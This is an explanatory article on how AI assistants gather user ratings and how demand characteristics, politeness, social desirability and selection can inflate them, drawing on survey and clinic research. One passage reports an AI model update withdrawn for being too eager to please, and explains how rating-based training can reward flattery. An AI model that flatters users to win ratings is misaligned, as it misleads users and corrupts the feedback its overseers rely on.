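# Demand characteristics and social desirability when an AI assistant collects its own ratings

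## How an assistant's ratings are collected and how they can mislead

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. The companies that make these assistants collect ratings from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, short questions shown during or after a chat, and sometimes interviews. They use the ratings to see whether the product is working, to choose between versions of it and, in some cases, to train it.

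A user's rating can depend on who asks for it and how, as well as on the quality of the help. Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied such effects. Demand characteristics are cues from which a respondent can infer what answer the asker hopes for, and they may change the answer. Social desirability bias is the shift of answers towards what other people approve of, compared with what the respondent would say unobserved. Politeness bias is the part of that shift that comes from not wanting to offend the asker. Reciprocity is the norm of returning a favour, and a user who has just received help can return it with a good rating.

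An AI assistant can ask users to rate a conversation that it conducted itself. How much this strengthens demand characteristics and social desirability effects is an open question, because most of the relevant experiments studied people answering other people or much older machines, and there is little direct evidence on current language models.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to put a pair of thumbs buttons under each response, without asking the user to rate it. Gemini labels its buttons "Good response" and "Bad response" and lets the user add a reason. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the conversation is sent with the rating, trained staff review the material, and Google uses it to develop products and machine-learning technologies. Anthropic keeps the whole rated conversation for up to five years and, according to its *Is my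 data used for model training?*, may use the feedback to analyse its services, do research and train models. ChatGPT users who have opted out of training can still rate responses, but OpenAI warns in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may then train on the entire conversation.

A thumbs-down can also mean different things. OpenAI directs users who want to report a safety or legal concern to the thumbs-down button, so some presses are complaints about content, from which the company can learn little about how useful the answer was. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023 and surveyed 526 users. They concluded that the features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourage discussion among users.

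A fixed prompt is a question that the company writes in advance and the interface displays in the same words to everyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, displays "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic treats the answer differently from a thumb rating. Its *Data usage* page describes the survey as a "simple product satisfaction metric" that records only the rating, and rules out training on the responses. A separate question may then ask for permission to look at the session transcript, and Anthropic receives nothing beyond the rating unless the user agrees. ChatGPT has a similar prompt, "Is this conversation helpful so far?", and another that reads "Do you like this personality?" The exact wording of these two is known second-hand, from Greasy Fork's *chatgpt Set GPT Feedback Display*, a browser script that hides both questions.

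The assistant may also write the request itself, as part of the conversation: "I hope that cleared things up. How would you rate my help?" The wording can then vary between users and draw on the earlier conversation. The nearest case in a developer's documentation is Claude-drafted feedback, a Claude Code feature that produces a written report rather than a rating. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts a report when a tool keeps failing, when it cannot help with something, when the user points out a mistake or Claude detects one, or when the user asks for a report. A card with the draft's title appears, by default at most three times in a session, and the user can edit, send or dismiss the draft. Nearly all of these triggers are failures, so the feature probably gathers more complaints than praise. A request for a rating could have quite different triggers, such as a user typing "thank you".

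The assistant is most involved when it conducts a full interview, asking the opening question, responding to the answer and choosing what to follow up. For example, Anthropic Interviewer is a research tool that runs on Claude and interviews Claude's users. Anthropic uses the responses for research, for improving its models and for publication.

A same-source rating is a rating that the user gives directly to the system being evaluated. An assistant-run survey is a survey whose questions come from the rated assistant. Both terms differ from "self-administered", which in survey research describes a questionnaire that respondents fill in themselves, without an interviewer. A thumbs button or a fixed prompt therefore counts as self-administered, but an interview in which an assistant gathers opinions of itself does not, because the assistant acts as the interviewer.

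### Who seems to be asking, and what happens to the answer

Politeness is directed at someone, so it matters who the user thinks is asking for the rating. With a silent button, the user may think that no one is asking, or that the company is. A fixed prompt is more ambiguous. "How is Claude doing this session?" refers to Claude in the third person, which suggests that Anthropic or the interface is asking. Yet Benenson (2026), in *Introducing*, a post that launched a tool for tracking the quality of coding assistants, described the survey as Claude Code asking for feedback on how it is doing, even though he went on to note that the data goes to Anthropic. This is one person's wording and doesn't show how most users think.

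When an assistant writes "How did I do?", the word "I" makes the model appear to be the one asking, even if the company instructed it to ask. The same is true when the assistant interviews the user, who has also spent several minutes answering its questions.

A company can tell users on the screen who is asking for their answers. Anthropic offers business customers a survey feature, still in beta, in which a card shows the employer's name and explains that answers go to the employer's administrators and not to Anthropic. This may remove any wish to please Claude, but users are now answering to their employer, whose opinion of them matters more. According to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, the file that administrators can export lists each respondent's email address beside the answers. The default questions are not neutral either. One begins "What's the most valuable thing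 you've done with Claude recently?" and then asks how the user could tell that the outcome was better than it would have been without Claude. A user who got nothing valuable out of Claude has to reject the premise before answering.

How much a distorted rating matters depends on how the company uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these uses in unusual detail. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users receive the new version, and it looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses shown side by side, and their usage patterns. After a release, staff monitor user feedback along with other signals. Ratings can also be used in training through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.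 Thumbs data was one of the reward signals for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

If every rating is half a point too high, a company that tracks the average over time will still notice a fall in quality, and a comparison between two versions will still come out right, because the error cancels. This breaks down near the top of the scale, where a user who already meant to give five out of five can't go higher. The error misleads when it differs between the things being compared. If one version flatters users more and earns better ratings that way, an A/B test will favour that version, and training that rewards thumbs-up will reinforce the flattery.

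### How an average can rise without better help

An assistant's average rating can rise without any change in the quality of its help. This can happen in three ways, which are easiest to tell apart with an example user for each.

Ana asks an assistant to write a letter cancelling her gym membership. The letter is usable but leaves out the notice period, which she has to look up herself. If she were alone with a blank form, she would rate the help 3 out of 5.

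Suppose the assistant closes by asking Ana whether it was helpful and how she would rate it. She still thinks the help deserves a 3, but she gives it a 4 because a 3 seems curt after such a friendly exchange. This is report distortion, the gap between what a respondent thinks and the rating they give. If a friend asked her that evening, she would say the help was so-so.

Suppose instead that the assistant had praised Ana's clear description of the problem and presented the letter as complete and ready to send. Ana then believes the letter is better than it is and sincerely rates the help a 4. This is opinion change, a real shift in what the respondent thinks, caused by something other than the quality of the help. Ana would also tell her friend that evening that the assistant was good. An anonymous form would not remove this error, since she has nothing to hide.

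Selection is a shift in the average rating that arises because some users are asked, or answer, more often than others. Suppose that five of ten users think the help deserves a 5 and the other five, including Ana, think it deserves a 3, so the true average is 4. Ana would report a 3, but she closes the window without answering. All five satisfied users answer, and only one of the others does. The recorded average is then 28 divided by 6, or about 4.7, although nobody misreported or changed their opinion.

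The three can add up, and a little notation keeps them apart. For each user, let *q* be the score that the help alone would earn in that user's eyes, *o* the opinion the user holds when the request arrives, and *r* the rating the user gives. Then

average *r* among those who answer − average *q* among all users = average (*r* − *o*) among those who answer + average (*o* − *q*) among those who answer + (average *q* among those who answer − average *q* among all users).

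The terms on the right are report distortion, opinion change and selection, in that order. The equation is exact, but a company observes only *r*, and only for the people who answered. It needs an experiment or a second source of information to estimate anything else. Any of the terms can be negative. For example, an annoyed user may exaggerate, and a rating button that users aren't prompted to press may attract mainly people with a grievance.

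Selection has many sources in current products, including who gets asked for a rating. In *Conversation Rating*, the chatbot vendor Quickchat AI lists three moments when its software requests one: after the assistant's second message, after 30 minutes of inactivity, and when the user closes the chat. A rating after the second message records a first impression, while one at the end of a long chat can come only from somebody who stayed that long. Claude Code's users can set the frequency of its survey as a probability between 0 and 1, or turn the survey off. If chance alone decides which sessions show the survey, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to see it, which removes one source of selection among those who leave it on. According to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, owners of business accounts can switch off thumbs ratings for every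 member.

Other people see the request and refuse it. The Key Discussions blog post *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* urges readers not to touch Claude Code's survey, warning that even dismissing it could give Anthropic the conversation for training. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, but users who believe the warning will still not respond, and users who care about privacy may expect different things of an assistant than others do. Cooper and Zafiroglu worry more broadly that people with limited digital literacy or access may be under-represented in feedback data. Their own respondents were mostly young (77.5 per cent were between 18 and 34), and 63.1 per cent were men. But they recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and partly through a paid research panel, so the skew may reflect how they recruited as much as who presses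 the feedback buttons.

### The size of an effect

Experiments on ratings use different scales, and half a point means more on a scale of 1 to 5 than on a scale of 1 to 100. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect, written *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

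Suppose a researcher gives 200 users the same mediocre letter and assigns them at random to two groups. One group rates it on a plain form, and the average is 3.6 out of 5. In the other group the assistant asks for the rating, and the average is 4.0. If the standard deviation in both groups is 0.8, then

*d* = (4.0 − 3.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

The assistant's request raised the average rating by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical user in the assistant's group gave a higher rating than about 69 per cent of the users who filled in the form. If individual scores had been twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.6, the same 0.4-point increase would have given a *d* of only 0.25, because it would stand out less against the ordinary differences between people. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Recruiting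 more users makes the estimate of *d* more precise but does not increase *d* itself.

A *d* of 0.5 measures the size of the shift but not its cause. Users whom the assistant asked for a rating may have answered out of politeness, or the request may have led them to think better of the letter. Selection could also contribute despite random assignment, if some users in each group decline to answer and dissatisfied users decline more often when the assistant asks.

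## Demand characteristics, or answering as the asker seems to want

The idea of demand characteristics comes from research on hypnosis. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Martin Orne (1962) described his team's attempt to test whether hypnotised people obey more readily than people who are awake. They needed a task that awake people would refuse, but could not find one. In one attempt, the experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up before the participants did, after five and a half hours. In another attempt, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still worked for hours, and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

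The word "experiment" seems to have made people unusually willing to do what they were asked. When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in a short experiment replied "Where?" to the same request. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they show obedience rather than distorted answers.

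Orne argued that participants also want the study to succeed. They try to be a "good subject", which to him meant someone whose behaviour supports the hypothesis, and they work out the hypothesis from whatever cues they can find. His list of cues includes campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter, the laboratory and the procedure itself. If a psychologist gives students a test, then some treatment, then the same test again, the students can tell that she expects a change.

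Orne also reported an experiment that varied the cues but kept the task the same. Other researchers had found various psychological effects in people deprived of sensory input, and he suspected that the careful medical screening, alarming release forms and panic button in those studies had produced some of these effects. In his experiment, participants spent four hours without any sensory deprivation in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had the release forms and a red panic button. A control group of ten sat in the same room without the button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of those differences passed even a lenient test of statistical significance.

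Demand characteristics change an answer only if the respondent notices the cue, infers what the asker wants, wants to go along with it, and is able to. Orne touched on these conditions only in passing, but later researchers have examined them separately. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) points out that someone who sees only one version of a questionnaire may be unable to work out which answer would help the researcher, and that someone who does work it out may not care. Ability is hardly an obstacle when people rate an assistant, since giving five stars is as easy as giving one. Users can also easily guess which rating is wanted if they assume that a company would like its product to score well, but whether they will want to comply is harder to predict.

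A user may also take a request for feedback as a request for honesty, especially if it mentions fixing problems. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. He thought participants who fully recognize what the experimenter expects may shift their responses the other way to be fair.

### Finding the answer without demand

Researchers cannot observe how a person would have answered without demand characteristics, because every way of asking contains some cue. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) therefore tried to bound that answer between two answers they could observe.

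In their model, a person chooses an action *a*, such as how much money to give away, and gets a payoff *v(a)* from it. The person also has a belief about the researcher's aim, *h*, which is +1 if the researcher wants high actions and −1 if the researcher wants low ones. The expected value E[*h*] runs from −1, when the person is sure that the researcher wants a low action, through 0, when either seems equally likely, to +1. The person then chooses *a* to make the following as large as possible:

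*U(a)* = *v(a)* + *φ* × E[*h*] × *a*.

The term *φ* is how strongly the person wants to please the researcher. If *φ* or E[*h*] is zero, the last part of the equation disappears and the person does what they would have done anyway. Otherwise they move towards what they think the researcher wants, until the drawbacks of going further would outweigh the benefit of pleasing the researcher.

The same model can describe a rating. Suppose Ana, whose assistant left the notice period out of her letter, thinks the help deserves a 3. Her discomfort at misreporting grows with the square of the distance between her rating *r* and her opinion *o*, so *v(r)* = −(*r* − *o*)²/2. Her best choice is then *r* = *o* + *φ* × E[*h*]. The report distortion is *φ* × E[*h*], her wish to please multiplied by her belief about what the asker wants.

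De Quidt and colleagues bound the undistorted answer by adding a deliberate cue, which they call a demand treatment. One group reads a message favouring high actions and another reads a message favouring low ones. If these messages are stronger than the study's existing cues, the first pushes people above their undistorted answer and the second pushes them below it.

Some invented numbers show why the strength of the message matters. Let *φ* be 1, let the scale allow decimals, and suppose the rating screen itself hints that the company wants a high score. In the model, a person treats each cue as correct with some probability and as pure noise otherwise. If Ana gives the hint a probability of 0.3, then E[*h*] is 0.3 and she gives a rating of 3.3. An explicit message changes her belief to

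E[*h*] = (*s* + *t*) / (1 + *s* × *t*),

where *s* is the existing hint (+0.3) and *t* is the new message, with a plus sign if it asks for a high rating and a minus sign if it asks for a low one. If she gives the message a probability of 0.6, a request for a high rating raises E[*h*] to 0.76 and a request for a low rating lowers it to −0.37. Her ratings would be about 3.8 and 2.6, and her real opinion of 3 lies between them. With a feebler message, to which she gives a probability of only 0.2, the two ratings would be about 3.5 and 3.1. Both are too high, and the bounds miss her opinion.

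The method thus assumes that people on average comply with the message rather than defy it, and that the message affects them more than the cues already there. De Quidt's team tested the first assumption by having about 1,000 people do a task twice, the second time with an explicit request. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not change and only 5 per cent moved the other way, so the overcorrection that Orne expected was rare. The second assumption cannot be tested directly, so the team made a rough check against five earlier studies of giving. Four had varied the participants' anonymity, and one had varied the presence of a white foreigner in Sierra Leone. Giving fell by about 21 per cent on average in those studies. In the team's own results, the difference was 17 per cent between opposed hints and 42 per cent between opposed explicit requests. This suggests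 that hints may be too weak to bound the answer when respondents feel watched.

The method also assumes that the message doesn't change the person's underlying preference, which may be false. Orne believed that participants are largely unaware that they are playing the good subject, and *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* argues that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences as well as altered reports. If a message from the company actually improves Ana's opinion of her letter, the company can no longer use bounds around her rating to infer what she would have thought without the message.

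### Hints and explicit requests

The seven experiments by de Quidt and colleagues had about 19,000 participants. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the rest from a panel representative of the US population. The 11 tasks are standard in behavioural economics. In the dictator game, for example, one participant divides a dollar with another, who has no say. Other tasks involved trust, bargaining, lying, investing at known or unknown odds, and choosing between money now and money in a week. In two tasks, participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, in one case for a bonus and in the other for nothing extra.

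The weaker messages stated an expectation: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more", or less, than they normally would. Averaged over the 11 tasks, the groups that read opposite messages differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stronger messages began "You will do us a favor if you", followed by the action, and produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations. The gaps ranged from 0.23, for pressing keys with a bonus, to 1.06, for people deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it.

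Both kinds of message changed people's stated beliefs about the researchers' aim by similar amounts, but the question offered only two answers, so it did not measure how sure people were. The request for a favour may have made people surer of the aim or more eager to please. An assistant's message could resemble either kind, since "we expect you'll love this answer" is a hint and "a good rating would really help us" is close to a request for a favour.

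Both averages overstate how far a single push moves people, because they measure the difference between groups pushed in opposite directions. A company that wants good ratings pushes only upwards. If both pushes had equal effects, each would account for 0.065 of the 0.13 gap, but their effects can differ. In the dictator game, the hint that people would give more raised giving by 0.26 standard deviations, while the opposite hint did almost nothing. In the investment game, the downward hint worked instead.

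For the explicit request, five of the tasks had a comparison group that read no message. The upward shifts in these tasks were 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.57 standard deviations, an average of 0.25. These shifts measure only what the request added to the cues already present. They are a guide to what might happen if a company added such a sentence to an existing rating prompt, but not to how distorted the ratings were beforehand.

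### Studies that found less

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, even with the same words. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told participants that they would do the researchers a favour by taking a higher or lower action than normal. The 236 students in the laboratory saw the sentence in red and heard it read aloud, yet the upward request moved their decisions by only 0.10 standard deviations on average, and the downward request had no clear effect. Among 756 people on Mechanical Turk, the shifts were 0.15 upwards and 0.08 downwards. On Prolific, another site that supplies paid participants, 732 people moved by 0.10 in each direction. The tasks differed from most of those in the earlier study, and the researchers also suggest that the Mechanical Turk population had changed or that their quality checks on participants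 made a difference.

Small effects can still mislead a researcher who has a large sample. Winichakul and colleagues compared two conditions that they expected not to differ, and asked participants for high answers in one and low answers in the other. These requests created a statistically significant difference in the two online samples, which were larger, but not in the laboratory sample. The same problem could arise in an A/B test of two versions of an assistant if one version asks for ratings more warmly than the other and the company compares many thousands of users.

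Telling people the hypothesis, without asking for a favour, has sometimes had no detectable effect on their responses. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 2,254 Prolific participants information about the hypothesis before a dictator game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. The information changed what participants believed about the study, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. Judgements and attitudes are closer to product ratings than dividing money is.

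Mummolo and Peterson ran the largest test of demand effects in surveys, repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. One measured whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their party, and another whether they support welfare more when the recipient is unlucky rather than lazy. Some respondents were told the hypothesis beforehand, and in one survey some were told the opposite hypothesis. Neither disclosure strengthened the expected result. Even an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis made a detectable difference in only some of the experiments, and no detectable difference when the researchers pooled them all.

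Inattention explains part of this. About a third of respondents who were given no information about the hypothesis picked the right one from a list afterwards, and in the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Many people had evidently not taken in what they read. Respondents in the later surveys also had a difficult task, because to strengthen the welfare result they had to realise that other people were reading about a different recipient and then adjust their own answer in the right direction.

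The study compared the experiment's effect on informed respondents with its effect on uninformed ones. A cue that raised everyone's answers equally would cancel out of this comparison, so the results cannot rule out that a whole set of ratings is too high.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, participants shifted towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21, where *g* is a version of *d* with a small correction for sample size. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.31, so the average is fairly certain.

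The effect in any particular setting is much less certain. According to the same analysis, a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, roughly one in four goes away from the hypothesis. A company that subtracted 0.21 standard deviations from every average rating would often make its estimate worse.

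### From standard deviations to thumbs-up

These effects are easier to judge as changes in the share of thumbs-up ratings. Suppose that each user has some underlying level of satisfaction, that these levels follow a bell curve, and that a user gives a thumbs-up when the level is above a fixed threshold. If 70 per cent of users give a thumbs-up, the threshold must lie 0.52 standard deviations below the average. A cue that raises everyone's answer by *d* has the same effect as lowering the threshold by *d*, so

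new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + *d*),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With *d* = 0.13, the sum inside the brackets is 0.52 + 0.13 = 0.65, and the share rises to about 74 per cent. With *d* = 0.5 it rises to about 85 per cent.

| Upward shift (*d*) | Where the figure comes from | A 70% share becomes |
|---|---|---|
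| 0.065 | Half the average gap between opposed hints | 72% |
| 0.13 | The whole of that gap | 74% |
| 0.21 | Average in the meta-analysis | 77% |
| 0.25 | Average upward shift after a request for a favour, in five tasks by de Quidt and colleagues | 78% |
| 0.5 | A medium effect by the common rule of thumb | 85% |
| 0.6 | The average gap between opposed requests for a favour | 87% |

A rise from 70 to 74 per cent means that about one in seven of the users who would have given a thumbs-down gives a thumbs-up instead. A rise from 70 to 85 per cent means that half of them do. The same shift changes the share of thumbs-up ratings less when it is already high, because few users are left to change. A *d* of 0.5 raises a 95 per cent share only to about 98 per cent. The calculation assumes that the cue affects everyone equally and does not affect who answers.

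### Paid participants and users of an assistant

The experiments with hints and requests studied people who had agreed to take part in research, usually for money, and none asked them to rate an AI assistant. Mechanical Turk workers have a practical reason to please researchers, who can reject poor work, and de Quidt and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rating above 95 per cent. A user who has just finished a chat faces no such penalty and can ignore the question, which would make effects on users smaller. However, the representative panel in the same study was at least as responsive as the Mechanical Turk workers, although its members were less used to taking part in experiments. Anxiety about approval ratings therefore probably explains little of the result.

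Demand effects may be larger for ratings than in the dictator game, because participants in the game had to give away money to please the researchers, while a user gives up nothing by adding a star. The evidence on whether this difference matters is mixed. Asking for a favour changed the amount of key pressing about 3.5 times as much when people earned no bonus for pressing. But in three other tasks, people responded to the researchers' messages about equally whether the money was real or imaginary.

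A more important difference is that participants in these tasks were not judging the researchers or anything the researchers had made. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) came much closer to a product rating, using 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people compared two pieces of technology. Respondents were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer it.

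Those respondents were speaking face to face with someone who had an obvious stake in the answer, so politeness and differences in status may account for much of the bias. A user who presses a thumbs button faces no interviewer. The model by de Quidt and colleagues allows the wish to please, *φ*, to depend on who is asking, and they mention that it might differ between a firm and a researcher. In their own experiments, researchers always did the asking, so they give no value of *φ* for a company, or for an assistant that writes "How did I do?"

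## Social desirability and politeness towards people and machines

Respondents in Bangalore who preferred the interviewer's own device may have wanted to spare its maker's feelings. Social desirability bias consists of this kind of politeness and the wish to look good oneself.

If *r* is the rating a user gives, and *u* is the rating the same user would give if nobody could connect it with them, then the whole bias is

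*r* − *u* = *s* + *p*,

where *s* is the shift that comes from wanting to look good and *p* is the politeness bias. Researchers cannot observe *u*, so they compare groups who answer in different ways, for example to an interviewer and on a form. The comparison shows how much more bias one method produces than the other. If people also shade their answers on the form, the comparison misses that part.

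### Looking good

Psychologists divide the wish to look good into impression management, in which people knowingly present themselves favourably, and self-deception, in which they believe the favourable version. A patient who tells her doctor that she has five drinks a week, knowing that it is ten, is managing an impression. If she believed it was five, she would write five on an anonymous form as well. Self-deception therefore affects *r* and *u* equally, and anonymity cannot remove it.

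Impression management can raise or lower the ratings people give an assistant. A user who suspects that their own muddled question caused a poor answer may rate it highly to avoid seeming unable to use the product. A programmer whose colleagues despise AI may give a low rating if those colleagues can see it. Anthropic's survey for business customers lets employers see who gave each answer, so employees may exaggerate what they have achieved with Claude to look productive.

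### Sparing the asker

In their book *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained politeness in terms of face, the self-image that people want others to respect. It includes positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A diner who tells the cook that the soup is bland threatens the cook's positive face. Asking the diner to fill in a questionnaire threatens the diner's negative face, because it takes up their time.

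Brown and Levinson proposed that the weight of such a threat is a sum:

weight = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be.

The more a remark threatens the listener's face, the more the speaker softens it, and if the threat is great enough, the speaker says nothing. A diner can soften criticism by praising the bread first or suggesting a little more salt, but a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't allow for such wording. Users who want to soften a 3 can only give a 4, which is report distortion, or leave the question unanswered, which contributes to selection.

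An assistant doesn't need to have feelings for this to happen. Users only need to respond as though it did, perhaps out of habit.

### When the asker wants criticism

Politeness and demand characteristics usually push a rating in the same direction, so it is easy to confuse them. They come apart when the asker plainly wants bad news. Suppose Ana's assistant writes, "Please be critical, so that I can improve." Ana now believes that a low rating would be welcome, but she still finds it awkward to call the letter mediocre. Adding social desirability to the earlier model of her rating gives

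*r* = *o* + *φ* × E[*h*] + *s* + *p*,

where *o* is her opinion, *φ* is her wish to please and E[*h*] is her belief about what the asker wants. If *o* is 3, *φ* is 1, E[*h*] is −0.3, *s* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, she gives a rating of 3.2. The request for criticism has lowered her rating, which is nevertheless still too high.

A patient is in a similar position when she understates her drinking even though she knows the doctor wants the truth.

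Demand characteristics can also influence answers without social desirability bias. A participant who fills in an anonymous form may, like Orne's "good subjects", give the answer that supports the hypothesis. Nobody can think less of the participant or take offence, so *s* and *p* are zero, but the wish to help the study remains. An experiment can separate the two effects by changing one condition at a time. Hiding the purpose of the question should weaken demand characteristics without affecting politeness, while anonymity should weaken politeness, perhaps without affecting demand characteristics.

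### Courtesy bias at the clinic

Health researchers use the term "courtesy bias" for politeness towards the people who provide a service. They usually look for it by comparing exit interviews, held at the clinic just after a visit, with interviews held elsewhere.

*How reliable are surveys of client satisfaction with healthcare services?* (Glick, 2009) compared answers to identical questions in exit interviews and in a household survey about the same local health centres in Madagascar. The exit interviews were strongly biased upwards on subjective questions, such as how staff treated the patient and how good the consultation was, but not on more factual questions about the building and its supplies. Brown and Levinson's theory would predict this, since a complaint about a nurse's manner threatens the nurse's face much more than a complaint about the roof does.

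When Hameed, Ishaque and colleagues (2018) planned a similar comparison in Pakistan, they took from Glick's study a gap of 15 percentage points, with 76 per cent of patients satisfied when interviewed at the clinic and 61 per cent at home. That is about 0.43 standard deviations, using the earlier conversion for thumbs-up ratings. Politeness may not explain the whole gap, because staff who know that researchers are interviewing patients outside the door may treat those patients better, which would make the higher ratings partly deserved.

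For their own study, *Does courtesy bias affect how clients report on objective and subjective measures*, Hameed and colleagues interviewed 1,404 women at family planning services and another 1,403 at home within three days of a visit. To limit any change in staff behaviour, they gave no advance warning and did the home interviews first. The services were of three types, and the results differed between them:

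| Service | Measure | At the facility | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics run by a charity | Said staff met all four standards of personal treatment | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| Small private centres | Satisfied with all six aspects of care | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| Temporary outreach camps | Said staff met all four standards of personal treatment | 16.0% | 76.3% |

The clinics and private centres show the expected pattern, although the gap at the private centres is only about 0.2 standard deviations. Women at the private centres also rated things like cleanliness and opening hours higher when they answered on the spot. Many of these centres occupy part of a house and depend on a single provider, so criticising the premises may have felt like criticising the provider.

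At the camps the difference was in the opposite direction and very large. Hameed and colleagues suggest that the women, most of whom had just been sterilised, felt free to complain because they did not expect to meet the staff again. That could explain why courtesy bias disappeared, but not why women interviewed at home gave much more favourable accounts. The researchers also suggest that anaesthesia had made the women at the camp forget what the staff had told them. The two groups at every service also consisted of different women, whom the researchers did not assign at random. Only about 160 women in each group came from the camps, so a few unusually bad days could have had a large effect.

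The largest difference between answers given at the facility and at home comes from a hospital in Dar es Salaam. In *The prevalence of disrespect and abuse during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania* (Sando, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2016), interviewers spoke to 1,914 women in a private room at the hospital three to six hours after they gave birth. Fifteen per cent reported some form of disrespect or abuse. When interviewers visited 64 of the women at home four to six weeks later, 70 per cent reported it. The share dissatisfied with their care rose from 1.2 to 28.6 per cent.

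Researchers can also check these answers against what happened. Observers watched 197 women and recorded that staff left 58 per cent of them uncovered during delivery. Fewer than 1 per cent of women interviewed at the hospital reported being uncovered during delivery or an examination, but 48 per cent did when interviewed at home, which is much closer to the observers' figure. Politeness may not explain the low figure at the hospital, however. Sando and colleagues point out that the women were exhausted and relieved, and had not had time to reflect. The first interview may also have drawn their attention to mistreatment and changed how they judged it by the second. If so, part of the change was in their opinions rather than in their willingness to report them.

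Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, found no clear difference between answers given at a health facility and answers given by telephone. They asked women in Nairobi and Lusaka 30 questions about how staff had treated them during childbirth, either face to face at the facility or by telephone one to two weeks after they left. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 70.2 at the facility and 69.3 by telephone in Nairobi, and 56.8 and 57.5 in Lusaka. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the results are compatible with a courtesy effect of up to about 3 points in either city, but not with one close to the gap in Dar es Salaam. The women interviewed by telephone still spoke to a person and had met the research team at the facility, so politeness may have affected the answers in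 both groups.

Courtesy bias may depend on whether a question concerns a person. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service*, from an Asian hospital, compared on-site interviews with later telephone interviews. By telephone, patients gave lower ratings to the staff's manner and explanations, but higher ratings to the waiting time for an appointment. If patients were generally kinder in person, all three ratings would have been lower by telephone.

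High clinic ratings alone are not evidence of courtesy bias. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, satisfaction at Nigerian health facilities tends to be high whatever their objective quality, and in one study at least 90 per cent of patients agreed with each of 20 positive statements about their care. Patients may have been polite, but they may also have had low expectations or tended to agree with any statement the interviewer read out. Some staff are also courteous. When trained people posed as clients at family planning services in Peru and Rwanda, the staff treated them with great respect.

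All these studies concern people who received care from other people. Patients may also fear that complaints will affect their future treatment, which is a stronger reason to hold back than politeness. A user who has asked an assistant for a letter rarely has this fear, so politeness alone would probably affect the user's rating less than the larger gaps suggest.

### Telling an interviewer how happy one is

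People have less reason to give polite answers to questions about life satisfaction, since the interviewer isn't responsible for their lives. If they still report higher satisfaction to an interviewer than on a form, the more likely reason is that they want to look good.

Conti and Pudney (2011), in *Survey Design and the Analysis of Satisfaction*, used the British Household Panel Survey, which asked the same people about their job satisfaction both in an interview and on a form they filled in themselves. People tended to report higher satisfaction to the interviewer. Because each person answered in both ways, differences between groups of people can't explain the result, but differences in the wording and position of the two questions might.

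An interviewer's physical presence does not fully explain why people exaggerate in their answers. Dolan and Kavetsos (2016), in *Happy Talk*, analysed British official statistics on well-being and found that people reported being happier by telephone than face to face, the opposite of what we would expect if physical presence made them exaggerate. Perhaps people find it easier to seem cheerful to someone who can't see their face or their home. However, the survey did not randomly assign people to telephone or face-to-face interviews, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

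### Franker with a computer

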